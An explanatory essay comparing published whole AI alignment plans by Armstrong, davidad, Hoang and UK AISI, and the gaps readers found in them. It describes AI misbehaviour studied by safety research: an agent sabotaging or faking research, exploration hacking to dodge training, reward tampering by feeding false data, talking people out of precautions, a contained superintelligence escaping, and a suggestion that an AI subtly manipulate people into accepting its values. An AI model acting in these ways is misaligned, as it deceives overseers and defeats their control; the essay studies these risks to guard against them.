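# Publishing complete AI alignment plans with their gaps marked for criticism

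## What is a complete alignment plan with marked gaps, and why publish one?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or at least of keeping it from causing a catastrophe. Developers train modern systems by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than writing in their goals line by line. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) follows a common division of what can go wrong. The reward may fail to match what the developers wanted, as when people reward an answer because it sounds right. Or the reward may be fine, but the system still learns a goal that differs from it in situations that training never covered. Researchers disagree about how likely this is to end in serious harm. Much of the worry concerns systems more capable than their supervisors, since a supervisor who cannot tell a good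 answer from a bad one cannot reliably reward the good one.

Most alignment papers address one part of this problem. A complete plan is a public sketch of all the steps that its author thinks lead from today's knowledge to safe advanced AI. Stuart Armstrong published one in 2019, OpenAI published one in 2022, and David Dalrymple (davidad) published *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* in 2023.

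An author first describes what the most capable AI systems, and the world around them, should look like if everything works. The author then lists the steps for getting there and explains what each step must deliver to the next. For example, a step called "learn human preferences" is of little use until the author explains what form the learned preferences will take and whether the next step can use them in that form. The author also states the assumptions that would make the plan fail if they were false, marks the known gaps, gives rough odds that the whole plan will work, and asks readers to find what is wrong with it. Real plans are less complete than this description.

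### Gaps the author knows about, and one the author does not

Armstrong, who called gaps "holes", distinguished two kinds. An implementation gap is one where researchers understand the solution in outline but have not worked it out or built it. A conceptual gap is one where the idea itself is missing, or nobody can repair it. A hypothetical plan shows the difference. Its end state is an AI research assistant that a company can trust to do safety research without a person checking every result.

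1. Survey: experts judge 100,000 examples of decisions that a research assistant might face.
2. Grader: engineers train a second model on those judgements, so that it can score any decision.
3. Practice: the assistant trains for months, with the grader's scores as its reward.
4. Exam: the company puts the assistant through simulated emergencies and releases it only if it behaves well in all of them.

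The author marks an implementation gap at the survey. Nobody has built a way to collect that many careful judgements affordably, but the remaining work is a matter of money and engineering. The grader has a worse gap, which is conceptual. Some decisions will have consequences that no expert can follow, so the grader will have no judgement to learn from, and the author has no idea what should replace it.

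A reader then notices another problem. The grader is accurate on ordinary decisions like those the experts looked at, but practice requires more than that. Over months of training, the assistant drifts towards whatever scores highest, including decisions that the grader wrongly scores too high. Neither step looks wrong by itself. The problem is the mismatch between what the grader provides and what practice needs, and the author, who perhaps wrote the two steps on different days, never compared them.

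Once found, a gap like this may be of either kind. Fresh expert judgements every week might keep the grader accurate, though it's possible that nothing would. Either way, unmarked gaps are the main thing a reader can supply, because the author's odds already account for the marked ones. Suppose the author gives each of the four steps a 70% chance of working if the earlier ones work. The whole plan then has a chance of 0.7⁴, or about 24%. If a reader's point cuts the practice step's chance to 10%, the plan's chance drops to about 3%. The plan already marks that the grader cannot learn from judgements nobody can make, so a reader who points this out tells the author nothing new unless they also offer a solution.

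### Agendas, techniques and safety cases

A research agenda is a list of questions to work on. It may form a complete plan, as Armstrong's was meant to, but a good agenda can also leave most of the plan unspecified. A paper on one technique covers even less. It can prove that a training method works under certain conditions without addressing who should use it or what for.

Safety cases are easier to confuse with whole plans. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers in such industries maintain one from the start of development until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues complain that alignment researchers have borrowed the term but argue mostly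 about the moment of release, when the developer has tested a system and found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made while developing them, and that tests are only one part of the argument.

A safety case done their way extends back to the design stage, which brings it closer to a whole plan, but it still has to be about a definite system. A whole plan is usually about systems that nobody has built, and it can contain gaps that no safety engineer would approve.

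### Hoang's five jobs

Authors have tried other formats for showing what is missing. *A Roadmap for Robust End-to-End Alignment* (Hoang, 2018) splits the design of an aligned AI into five jobs and gives each to a character. Erin collects data about the world. Dave uses the data to infer the likely states of the world, and Charlie scores how desirable each one is. Bob turns the scores into rewards. Alice, the only one who acts on the world, chooses the actions that earn the most reward.

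Hoang wanted to cover the entire design because a system is only as robust as its weakest part, and because researchers who work only on problems they have already identified will overlook others. Hoang warns that the roadmap is "full of gaps and false good ideas" and offers it as a starting point for others.

Some of the marked gaps are specific. People disagree about which states of the world are good, and one of Hoang's suggestions is that Charlie score each state by taking a chosen quantile of everybody's scores for it. At one half, the group's score is the median person's. At one tenth, if more than 10% of people score a state below some value, the group's score is also below that value, which gives a minority some protection against outcomes it hates. Hoang does not know how best to choose the quantile. It is also unclear whether a 5 from one person means the same as a 5 from another,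 because in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility, multiplying all of a person's scores by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the preferences they represent.

Hoang hopes that the five jobs are independent enough for people to tackle them separately. This looks like the roadmap's most questionable assumption, and Hoang's own account of Bob's job is the best evidence against it. If Bob simply passes on Charlie's scores, Alice may find that the easiest way to get more reward is to feed Erin false data, so that Dave infers that the world is in a wonderful state and Charlie scores it highly. Bob must design rewards that prevent this. Hoang tentatively suggests rewarding Alice less when Dave reports more uncertainty, but then Alice could also gain by making Dave overconfident. Hoang also proposes another AI to test Dave's inferences, which would help if Alice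 could not tamper with the tests. A team that worked only on Dave's job might never consider these problems.

### A safety case with blank boxes

Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute chose a much narrower target. They imagine a company that uses a slightly superhuman AI agent for its own AI research. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps twelve hours, and sends out something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. The agent might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. To make it honest, the company trains it through debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer, a human judge or a model imitating one decides which is right, and the systems receive rewards based on that decision.

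A developer would have to defend four claims:

- Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
- At that level of play, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
- Further training during use keeps the error rate below a limit, ε.
- An agent with that error rate cannot do unacceptable harm in this setting.

For the last claim, the developer estimates Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could add up to successful sabotage. In a hypothetical session where the agent takes 10,000 actions and ε is 0.1%, the developer should expect up to ten bad actions, so Z should be well above ten. Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent uses those ten as cleverly as an enemy would.

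Buhl and colleagues draw the argument as a diagram in which claims branch into smaller claims until they reach boxes for evidence. The diagram also includes "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine the evidence. Where they do not know how to support a claim, they leave the box blank. One blank box is for the claim that exploration hacking is the main obstacle to reaching best play. In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying certain strategies that would earn high reward, so that training cannot reinforce them. They call their focus on it mostly a hunch. They list half a dozen early ideas for ruling it out but say they do not know how to do so reliably, which they describe as a major gap. By Armstrong's distinction, the gap is closer to the conceptual end.

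They concede that the argument is not strong with current techniques. It does give them a list of problems for other people to work on, in five areas: better debate protocols, experiments, exploration hacking, settings where a few errors could be disastrous, and the move from honest answers to aligned actions. UK AISI's alignment team made this a general method in its May 2025 agenda. The team proposes to break alignment proposals down into such sketches, restate the gaps as problems in established fields such as complexity theory, and fund specialists who do not yet work on alignment to solve them.

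Researchers have since made progress on some of the sketch's gaps. One was obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into sub-claims so hard that an honest opponent cannot find the false one. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) have one debater propose the sub-claims and the other only assign probabilities to them. The proposer must then show that some probability is wrong, so the estimator wins if neither side can locate a flaw. They prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest proposer with comparable computing effort. But an honest proposer is sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities would not overturn it. Whether the arguments people care about are stable was another gap marked in the sketch. In *Exploration Hacking*,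 Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained models to exploration hack, as the sketch had suggested, so that researchers can test remedies on them.

The debate proof also had an unmarked gap. An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities of sub-claims instead of marginal ones (the chance that a sub-claim is true, whatever the others turn out to be). Chen, Li and Xun, three of the current version's six authors, found and fixed the error.

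Readers of the forum version of UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* criticized gaps that it had marked. One argued that completely solving exploration hacking would mean getting an AI to hand over any knowledge that people can verify, which contains most of the difficulty of alignment. If that is right, the sketch marks the gap in the right place but badly understates its size. Another reader doubted that the containment would hold. One author agreed that the claim about limited harm was the weakest of the four, and that the team had not stressed enough the chance that the agent would talk people out of the precautions or tamper with its own training. A third reader urged the team to work out in advance which questions to ask a trustworthy agent in order to end the dangerous period. A complete plan needs that answer even though a safety case does not, because the answer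 is part of the plan's end state.

### The argument for public plans

*A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* (December 2022) explained why organisations should publish their plans. Rob Bensinger wrote it, with help from Nate Soares, to present a point of Eliezer Yudkowsky's. All three worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies alignment. OpenAI had recently published its plan, and although Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the approach, they thought it very important that OpenAI had a plan and had made it public.

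They argued that writing a plan helps a project, even though they did not expect events to follow anybody's plan. The project has to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where somebody can see if two of them conflict. When new information changes the plan, the project can notice the change and update the beliefs and policies that depended on the old version. An organisation without a written plan can revise its views a little at a time and never discover that its strategy no longer follows from them. Publishing the plan also lets the rest of the field debate the big picture, and puts organisations in some sort of competition to have the most reasonable plan.

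Plans are easier to compare when they address a common set of problems. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) sorts research agendas by which problems on davidad's list they could address. It counts 24 agendas for specifying human values and six for building a system that does not resist correction.

Bensinger's post challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans too, with branches for uncertainties they expected to resolve later. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had a plan, even a secret one. Bensinger added that nobody had checked this with the companies, and Soares guessed that individuals there had different plans, or parts of plans, that the organisation had not agreed on. The post also challenged readers to write down their own criticisms of OpenAI's plan before Yudkowsky and Soares published any. The three wanted to know whether the field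 would catch fatal flaws without MIRI's help.

The post allows organisations to leave sensitive parts of their plans vague. Some good ideas sound strange, and a short public statement might permanently put people off them. Other details could help competitors build more capable AI. Even so, Bensinger wanted something much more concrete than a promise to build the technology first and be conscientious afterwards. Vagueness also makes a plan harder to criticise, because readers cannot find an unmarked gap in a step they cannot see, and the steps an organisation most wants to hide may be the ones its plan most depends on.

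All this is reasoning about how organisations behave, and the post gives no example of a plan that improved because its authors wrote it down. Buhl and colleagues later reported that writing their sketch had clarified their thinking and suggested new research. This is a little evidence of such a benefit, though they were judging their own method.

When a commenter asked what MIRI's own plan was, a staff member replied that "we don't currently have one" for solving alignment. MIRI had committed to a set of research directions in 2017, concluded in late 2020 that they were moving too slowly, and was now helping to fund any neglected idea that seemed even slightly hopeful. The defence was that MIRI was not building advanced AI, and that a plan is crucial for those who are. This is a fair point about who poses the danger, but it doesn't explain as well why an institute choosing which ideas to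 fund would not gain from setting out its own assumptions in one place, where outsiders could question them.

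## What gaps did Stuart Armstrong mark in 2019, and which did readers find?

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted to give a powerful AI a goal it could pursue safely without constant supervision. His agenda describes how to turn one person's preferences at one moment into a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome so that an agent can prefer higher scores. He aimed for an adequate function and distrusted elegant ones, which might be simple because they drop things people care about.

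The agenda starts from a paper Armstrong co-wrote, which proved that nobody can work out what an agent wants just by watching it, unless they assume something about how rational it is. Someone who loses at chess may be a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose. Let p be the rule by which an agent turns a goal R into behaviour, p(R), and let q be a rule that turns any goal into the behaviour p would produce for the opposite goal. Then q(−R) = p(R), so however long observers watch, they can't tell whether the agent is following p with goal R or q with goal −R. Choosing the simpler explanation doesn't help much, because q is barely more complicated than p. Armstrong explained in a podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), that he needed evidence from somewhere other than behaviour.

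### From a thought to a utility function

Armstrong looked for what people really want in their mental models, where they picture a small part of the world and judge one thing better than another. Someone planning a trip to the cinema may imagine going with a friend, imagine going alone, and prefer the first. Armstrong calls this a partial preference because nearly everything else in the universe could change without affecting it. He admits he is assuming that such judgements are what people really want, and that no fact about the brain makes this assumption necessary. In its defence, he argues that when people knowingly lie about their preferences, what they say differs from what they are modelling.

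The AI then needs to know what the parts of a mental model refer to, which is known as the symbol grounding problem. Armstrong would test each guess by its predictions. For example, a brain pattern that researchers think stands for hunger should predict eating. If it appears only when the person is having sex, they have guessed wrong.

People have never considered most situations, so the AI also has to ask them what they would prefer, or work out what they would answer. Armstrong restricts the AI to "one-step hypotheticals", short questions that take a person only a little way from their present experience, because a long build-up could create the preference it was meant to reveal. Even a short question can prompt several judgements at once. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives the example of whether ten firefighters should enter the burning Notre-Dame to save a relic said to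 be part of the True Cross, if there is a 10% chance that all of them will die.

Next, the procedure groups similar partial preferences, extends each group to cover all possible worlds, puts the groups on a common scale and adds them up, weighting each by how strongly the person feels. Preferences about the person's own identity, such as wanting to believe only the truth, seemed more fragile to Armstrong. He suggested combining them with a softened minimum, so that a large gain on one could not easily make up for losing another. Finally, meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences, raise or lower the weights.

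In a made-up example, a woman can give £100 to charity or save it. Giving scores 1 for generosity and 0 for thrift, and saving scores the reverse. Generosity has weight 2 for her and thrift has weight 2.5, so saving wins by 2.5 to 2. But she wishes she were more generous, and this wish multiplies the weight of generosity by 1.5, so giving now wins by 3 to 2.5.

Nobody yet knows how to measure any of these inputs. Neuroscientists cannot read the 2 and the 2.5 from a brain, and the woman may not know them herself. The multiplier matters just as much, because she would save the money if it were below 1.25. The common scale is also a choice. Armstrong was setting the best possible outcome at 1 and the average outcome at 0, but he told the Future of Life Institute that he had found no method with all the formal properties one would want.

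He answered that errors in the weights should change what the AI does without much changing how good the result is. An AI that weighted two moral theories 45% and 55% might build a very different world from one that weighted them equally, but if the equal split is no disaster, the 45/55 split shouldn't be either. This is partly a requirement he placed on the method. He said that if a small change in the synthesis led to disaster, something would have gone wrong with the whole approach.

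### The gaps Armstrong marked

Armstrong numbered the agenda 0.9 and called it a prerelease. He put the chance that this route to safe AI is possible at "10+%", and the chance that some of the ideas would be very useful to other alignment methods at 95%. He saw many implementation gaps but no large conceptual ones. He warned, however, that the organisers of the Dartmouth conference, who hoped in 1956 to make great progress on AI in one summer, could have said the same of their plan with some justification. Armstrong's low odds are compatible with his seeing no large conceptual gaps, since a plan with many steps can fail at any of them.

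Armstrong had several reasons for covering every step roughly before perfecting any. He wanted to discover early if some step was impossible. He also thought that researchers could apply a lot of machine learning to an unsolved step with some hope of success, but that this wouldn't help if the idea behind the step was wrong. And a researcher who knows what a solution is for can tell how good it has to be. The agenda doesn't need a complete theory of how symbols get their meaning, for example, only one good enough to define partial preferences. Armstrong had prepared by writing many short posts for the agenda to link to, as he noted in *Combining individual preference utility functions*. Most of them hinted at solutions without spelling them out. He reported that writing the agenda had clarified so much for him that parts of it came to seem obvious.

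Section 4 of the agenda lists its limits. Some concern scope. Armstrong leaves open how to combine different people's utility functions, and accepts that an evil person's function will be evil. Two other limits worried him more. People dislike having values assigned to them, so they would probably reject an AI's account of their preferences whatever it contained, and he told the Future of Life Institute that he had no way to capture this within the system. People also want to keep improving morally, and he described as a "large hole" his inability to fully define improvement in a way that separated it from random drift.

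These look like fairly large conceptual gaps, even if Armstrong could call them limits of the method, because an AI that people reject, or one that freezes their moral growth, would not be the end state he wanted. He also made an uncomfortable suggestion for dealing with rejection, which was that the AI might subtly manipulate the person towards accepting the function if it seemed safe enough. A reader objected that people who found out would trust the AI less and rebel more.

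### A robot with odd values

Later in 2019 Armstrong worked through the procedure for an imaginary robot in *Full toy model for preference learning*. The robot sorts blue eggs ("bleggs") and red cubes ("rubes") from a conveyor belt into bins. For example, it prefers a rube in the rube bin to one on the floor. The robot's answers vary with the phrasing of the question, so each preference has an average weight and a spread. It also dislikes seeing any object move a step to the right on the belt, towards the exit.

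The procedure gave sensible results for the bins but not for bleggs on the belt. The robot had no preference comparing bleggs on the belt with bleggs on the floor, so the procedure gave both groups the same average value. Positions further right on the belt are worse, so those on the left scored above the average and came out better than the floor. Common sense suggests that no position on the belt should be better than the floor. Armstrong had given the robot a meta-preference that only the bins should matter, which reduced the weight of the belt preferences to zero, but a real person might have no such meta-preference. The exercise led him to think there might be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences.

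It was less informative about machine learning, because Armstrong put in noise and unimportant differences between questions, then assumed that an algorithm would label them correctly. He pointed out that this part would benefit most from a real system. One reader doubted that answers to questions were good enough data. People struggle to use a consistent scale when some things matter to them thousands of times more than others, and they may not know they are doing it badly.

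After *Partial preferences and models*, Armstrong also revised his basic definition of partial preferences, in July 2019 and again in September. The July version, in *Toy model piece #1*, allowed preferences to run in a circle, as if someone preferred each Australian city to the last all the way round the coast. No utility function can represent such preferences, so he needed a further step to handle them.

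### What readers found

One reader of the agenda commented that they kept thinking of an obstacle and then finding it in the next section. Other comments were more directly relevant to the claim that no large conceptual gaps remained.

The most damaging objection was to the step that extends partial preferences to all possible worlds. Armstrong had written that standard machine learning should already be up to this. A reader who valued positive conscious experiences replied that they had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contained a mind having one. The reader thought this looked like a very hard philosophical problem, and that researchers might first have to understand what people are doing when they philosophise. Armstrong answered that the problem belonged under symbol grounding, and agreed that standard machine learning was not up to it "yet, at all".

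Moving the problem to another step does not solve it. Armstrong's method grounds symbols by correlation. He defended this by arguing that partial preferences mostly concern normal human experience, where it matters little which of several closely correlated things a symbol refers to. But in an arbitrary physical system, the usual signs of consciousness may not correlate with consciousness itself. This leaves a conceptual gap, because the extending step needs something that the grounding step was not designed to supply, and nobody knew what would supply it.

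The reader who had been impressed by the agenda doubted that a utility function was the right kind of object to produce. Suppose a designer wants a robot that accepts correction, and has a detector that scores ways of making decisions. A utility function scores outcomes, so the designer must translate between the two, and each translation can introduce errors. Armstrong argued for utility functions because he thought other kinds of preference tend to drift. Someone who prefers cherry pie to chocolate mousse, maple pie to cherry pie and mousse to maple pie will end up with a dessert that depends on the order of the offers. He also argued that a utility function can represent almost any pattern of preferences, though he conceded that constructing it might lose something.

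*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) made a related criticism: utility functions don't allow for the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale. The robot's belt is a small example, since the procedure invented a comparison that the robot had never made. Armstrong himself said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), that the value of the *Mona Lisa* in human lives is undefined for people who haven't worked it out. He thought a cautious mixture of the possible answers would do, since most of them keep both art and people. This may well prevent a disaster, but it doesn't show that the resulting utility function describes what anyone prefers.

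The agenda argues that even a rough version of the function would rule out most catastrophes. If an AI considered ending all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful, people would see at once that this was wrong, so a very intelligent AI would see it too. A reader asked how the AI's intelligence could ensure that the function was right if a separate algorithm produced it and then handed it to the AI. This was partly a misunderstanding. Armstrong explained that the AI would itself be approximating the ideal synthesis. The reader accepted this but asked how anyone could be confident that the ideal synthesis captured what people care about. Armstrong replied that much of the agenda argued for that, but that more research was needed. His argument therefore covers poor approximations of the right definition but doesn't show that the definition is right.

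*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9* questioned the strategy of drawing the whole design first. Engineers learn how water and concrete behave before they design a dam, and alignment researchers did not yet know the equivalent facts about learning values. The post also argued that too many parts were designed by hand. In image recognition, large models with a lot of computing power had beaten systems built from hand-picked features, a pattern that the computer scientist Rich Sutton called "the bitter lesson". Asked about this lesson in a Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong said that it applies where researchers can check the result, such as whether a program has won a game. They have no correct utility function to compare with the one they get, so he added constraints by hand to rule out disasters that more data would not.

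In the comments on a follow-up post, another researcher made a similar argument, saying that a superintelligent AI would surely know what people wanted, so the problem was to make it care. Armstrong replied that the AI could learn what people say they want, or what they would say on reflection, but that "what humans want" has no definition without added assumptions. If he was right, every alignment plan needs such assumptions, though not necessarily his.

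### After version 0.9

Armstrong planned to refine the agenda with readers' comments and publish a version 1, but none seems to have appeared. According to EA Forum's *Aligned AI*, he launched a company of that name in February 2022 to work on value extrapolation, the problem of carrying values over from familiar situations to unfamiliar ones. In *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, he called solving this problem "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment".

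This narrower project grew out of the old one. In 2019 he had said that human values are contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and that only their being underdefined was really hard to deal with. The reader's question about conscious experience had been an example of that problem. *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI* gives another reason for the choice: progress on such a central problem would count as progress on alignment in general, without the risk that one error would make all the work useless. A reader complained that the post announced an exciting development without explaining what it was.

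Armstrong was more specific on AXRP. He described an AI trained on pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". When the AI learns that the face and the word don't always match, it should notice that its goal has become ambiguous and propose both readings. The company had published a benchmark for this. In the hard version, an AI trained on videos of happy people might fill the universe with videos. Armstrong believed, but had not proved, that an AI with a good model of the world would easily find the other reading, in which actual people are happy. He thought getting the right reading onto the list was most of the difficulty. He put 40% odds on there being a formula that would let researchers set aside every reading in which the AI merely captures its own reward signal. He had come to see the question of whether human values could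 be extended safely to very strange situations as much more experimental than theoretical.

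## What did davidad's 2023 plan propose, and what became of it?

Davidad, a software engineer, wanted to specify as little as possible, whereas Armstrong wanted to give an AI as full an account of a person's preferences as he could. In December 2022 davidad published the Open Agency Architecture (OAA), a plan for using powerful AI without trusting it. Before anyone carried out a course of action the AI proposed, the AI would have to supply a mathematical proof that the action was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. He hoped this would protect people from dangerous AI for long enough to work out what an AI should ultimately value.

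### How the plan would work

The first task is to build a formal model of the world. AI systems of roughly human ability would help scientists translate existing knowledge, from quantum chemistry to the behaviour of the atmosphere, into a precise language. People would then check the result line by line. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an April 2023 explainer by Kolly and Segerie based on conversations with davidad, compares the model to a cross between Google Earth and two video games.

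Nobody could be sure that such a model was right, so davidad would use a set of models. He took this idea from infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when you can't sensibly assign something a single probability. If M is the set of models and π is the AI's proposal, the proof must show that P(catastrophe | π) ≤ ε under every model in M. Suppose M contains three models, under which the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, 0.4% and 2%. The lowest ε the proof could establish is then 2%, even if the third model seems far-fetched.

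People would also write a specification that defines catastrophe and adds a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water. Davidad thought they could do this without agreeing on what is good, just as someone who knows nothing about music can protect their hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels. He hoped to define many harms as violations of a person's boundaries, which would cover violence and pandemics but probably not cancer, because it happens inside the boundary.

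A much more capable AI, sealed inside a secure computer, would then search for a proposal that scored well. Davidad added several rules to keep the search from favouring drastic proposals:

- The score depends on everything that happens along the way, since otherwise the ends could justify any means.
- It stops rising once the chance of success reaches a level such as 98%, because an AI can nearly always become a little more certain of success by gaining more power.
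- It falls if the world departs from the course it would have taken without powerful AI.

Under the last rule, an AI could score well by forcing people to behave as predicted. To prevent this, Davidad proposed making the models very uncertain about human behaviour. He expected that leaving people alone would then be the best strategy.

The next step is formal verification, which means proving mathematically, in a form a computer can check, that a system meets a written specification. Finding the proof might take superhuman ability, but a small program could check it, and engineers could verify that program. People would only have to understand the model and the specification. Davidad expected these to be far simpler than the proposal, much as scientific laws are simpler than engineering blueprints.

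Finally, the system runs on a shutdown timer. Nothing that happens after the deadline affects its reward, so it gains nothing by persuading people not to switch it off, and people can change the specification before the next run. The length of a run matters because the specification has to remain adequate throughout. In 2022 davidad suggested decades for the top-level system. Kolly and Segerie give a week as an example, and warn that relying on a partial specification for decades could be risky.

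### The 13 problems

In August 2023 davidad published *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, which pairs each problem with the part of his plan that would deal with it.

| | Problem | Davidad's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human values are fragile and hard to specify | Specify only the absence of catastrophe and a few limited tasks, in terms of a formal world-model |
| 2 | AI systems tend to resist correction | Build in a shutdown timer |
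| 3 | Protecting the world from dangerous AI takes dangerous capabilities | Negotiate the aims internationally and control computing hardware |
| 4 | Goals learned in training may fail in new situations | Prove that the system meets the specification |
| 5 | Almost any goal gives an AI reasons to seek power | Cap the score, penalise side effects and limit the time |
| 6 | The necessary plans may be too complex for people to understand | Let people check the model and specification, and a computer check the plan |
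| 7 | Superintelligence can fool human supervisors | Let people audit specifications instead of judging apparent results |
| 8 | Superintelligence can hack software supervisors | Verify the computers and the proof checker first |
| 9 | Humans cannot be full parties to a bargain between superintelligences | Accept only proposals that provably respect people's boundaries |
| 10 | Humanlike minds are not necessarily safe | Do not rely on them for the most consequential tasks |
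| 11 | Somebody else may deploy unsafe superintelligence first | Limit and monitor computing power worldwide |
| 12 | A contained superintelligence might escape | Limit the complexity of its proposals and control physical access |
| 13 | The process should be fair to everybody | Let stakeholders bargain over their differing models and specifications |

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* reuses the problems as a checklist and counts 29 agendas for problem 4, 26 for problem 7 and none for problem 6. The zero is odd because the core of davidad's own plan is to have a computer check what people cannot understand. The counts are therefore probably rough.

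At least six of the plan's answers depend on formal verification, though the list format makes this hard to see. Answers 4, 6 and 8 explicitly call for it. Auditing a specification (7) and requiring proposals that provably respect boundaries (9) protect people only if something checks the AI's proposals against those requirements. When a reader asked what would stop a system from persuading people to ignore the timer (2), davidad replied that formal verification would prevent it from learning a goal that gave it a reason to. If nobody can produce the proofs, all six answers fail. The proofs are also only as reliable as the world-model, which appears in the list as the second half of answer 1.

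A reader worried that some of the mathematics was unfinished and might not be ready in time. Davidad agreed, called OAA more like a research agenda with a story about how to combine the results, and said that "even I think it's only about 30% likely to work in time". That is higher than Armstrong's "10+%", but still low for something meant to prevent a catastrophe. If the 13 answers were equal and independent steps, each would need about a 91% chance of working to give the plan a 30% chance, because 0.3 to the power of 1/13 is about 0.91. Making one of them certain would then raise the plan's chance only to 33%.

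But the answers are not independent. Suppose instead that there is a 40% chance of somebody producing the proofs and, if they do, a 75% chance that everything else works. The total is again 30%, but raising the first figure to 80% would now double it. The number of steps also depends on how the author divides the plan. Davidad's original 2022 post, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, based the plan on four hypotheses: that science can supply a good enough model, that people can write a good enough specification, that the proofs will become feasible soon enough, and that time limits work. If these were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 74% to give the same total. This version is more useful to a critic because it makes the assumptions that the answers share explicit.

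Davidad claimed that if any of the four hypotheses were false, people would find out before deployment, so the result would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is convincing for the proofs, since nobody uses a proposal that lacks one, but less so for the world-model. If every model in the set leaves out some way of causing harm, the proof may still succeed, and Kolly and Segerie concede that infra-Bayesianism doesn't help with possibilities that nobody has thought of.

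### Can anyone check a model of the world?

One reader of the list doubted that the proofs were feasible even in principle. Model checking, the kind of verification davidad had in mind, works through the states a system could get into, and the world has far too many to check. Researchers would either run out of computing time with some states unchecked, or group similar states together and depend on having chosen the groups well.

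Davidad accepted that researchers would have to lump states together and that more precise results would take more computing, but he argued that the proof could still be sound. For each lump, researchers can calculate a range of probabilities for what happens next that covers every state inside it. If the ranges are too wide, researchers can't prove that the proposal is safe enough, and it stays in the box. He didn't expect existing methods to scale well, and was counting on powerful AI to help find the proofs. The reader suspected that the real difficulty was inventing a language for writing the world-model, and davidad agreed that this was "the hard part".

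This looks like a conceptual gap, at least in 2023. Davidad wanted a single formalism to cover seven kinds of mathematical model, from stochastic differential equations to probabilistic logic programs, but none existed. According to Kolly and Segerie, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who helped develop infra-Bayesianism, said only three people in the world fully understood it. That would be a serious obstacle for a project that needs experts from every science to check its work.

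Davidad thought the world-model would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider and would need no physics below the level of quantum chemistry. A reader who had worked on quantum chemistry simulations for years replied that simulating a cube of material one nanometre across can take days on hundreds of processor cores. Davidad gave a partial answer in a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. He said that a world-model in his sense isn't a simulator and should let somebody prove, for example, that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%, without predicting the weather. But in the 2023 version, developers would also train the AI inside the model, so the computing power needed to run it mattered too.

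### Manipulation, robots and a missing Super Mario

Another reader asked how to formally specify that an AI must not manipulate people, since the specification might need a complete account of human values, or of how to do philosophy well, to tell a manipulative argument from a good one. Davidad replied that the superintelligence would never argue about values with anyone and would offer only a proof that its proposal met the specification. He added that the penalty for changing the course of the world, together with the models' uncertainty about people, would steer the search away from proposals that involved propaganda.

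The reader then asked how davidad would define such a change. Anything useful that an AI does will have many knock-on effects, so the penalty has to allow those while ruling out propaganda. Another participant suggested that the AI might not need propaganda and that short time limits would help, but admitted that this didn't directly answer the question. Nobody offered a definition. Davidad had presented the penalty as part of a solution, but it seems to contain an unmarked conceptual gap.

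A later reviewer asked for a concrete account of how the approach would let a superintelligence design an efficient factory that makes robots, and prove it safe. The reviewer found this quite implausible, but thought AI would have to do at least this much to be useful. In the 2026 interview, davidad described a narrower case, a factory whose builders verify that it makes only protective masks. He would also restrict a contained superintelligence to problems with exactly one right answer, if necessary by adding 50 tie-breaking criteria, so that it could not hide anything in its reply. He estimated that such tasks produce 5–12% of GDP. This clarifies what the approach could cover, but it leaves out most of the economy, and he still gave no worked proof.

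People had been asking for a small demonstration from the start. One reader of the 2022 post observed that much depends on finding a set of models wide enough that any dangerous proposal fails under at least one of them, yet narrow enough that some useful proposal passes under all of them. The reader argued that if this is possible, there should be a toy example. Davidad agreed and said he planned to produce one.

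Nate Soares of MIRI was sceptical that the technical hopes would work out, but he credited davidad with basing the plan on narrow, specific machinery that people could test. Kolly and Segerie listed some early tests, including an "infra-Bayesian Super Mario", and scheduled the first projects for the third quarter of 2023. About two years after the explainer, Segerie reviewed the plan's progress and named the complete lack of prototypes as the chief worry. Segerie argued that somebody should have done the Super Mario project by then if it was easy, and that people needed to know if it was hard. A reader who had studied infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy for six months replied that neither of them could guess what the project was supposed to be. This suggests that even the simplest proposed test was not yet well defined.

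### Who would agree to it?

Kolly and Segerie also had political doubts about the plan, since the major AI companies would have to stop building larger models for at least a year. The AI needed to write the world-model would probably also be able to do AI research, and so perhaps to improve itself. The world would therefore need firm coordination just when racing ahead was most tempting. For this reason, they thought OpenAI's plan, which needed AI only to help with alignment research, might be more realistic.

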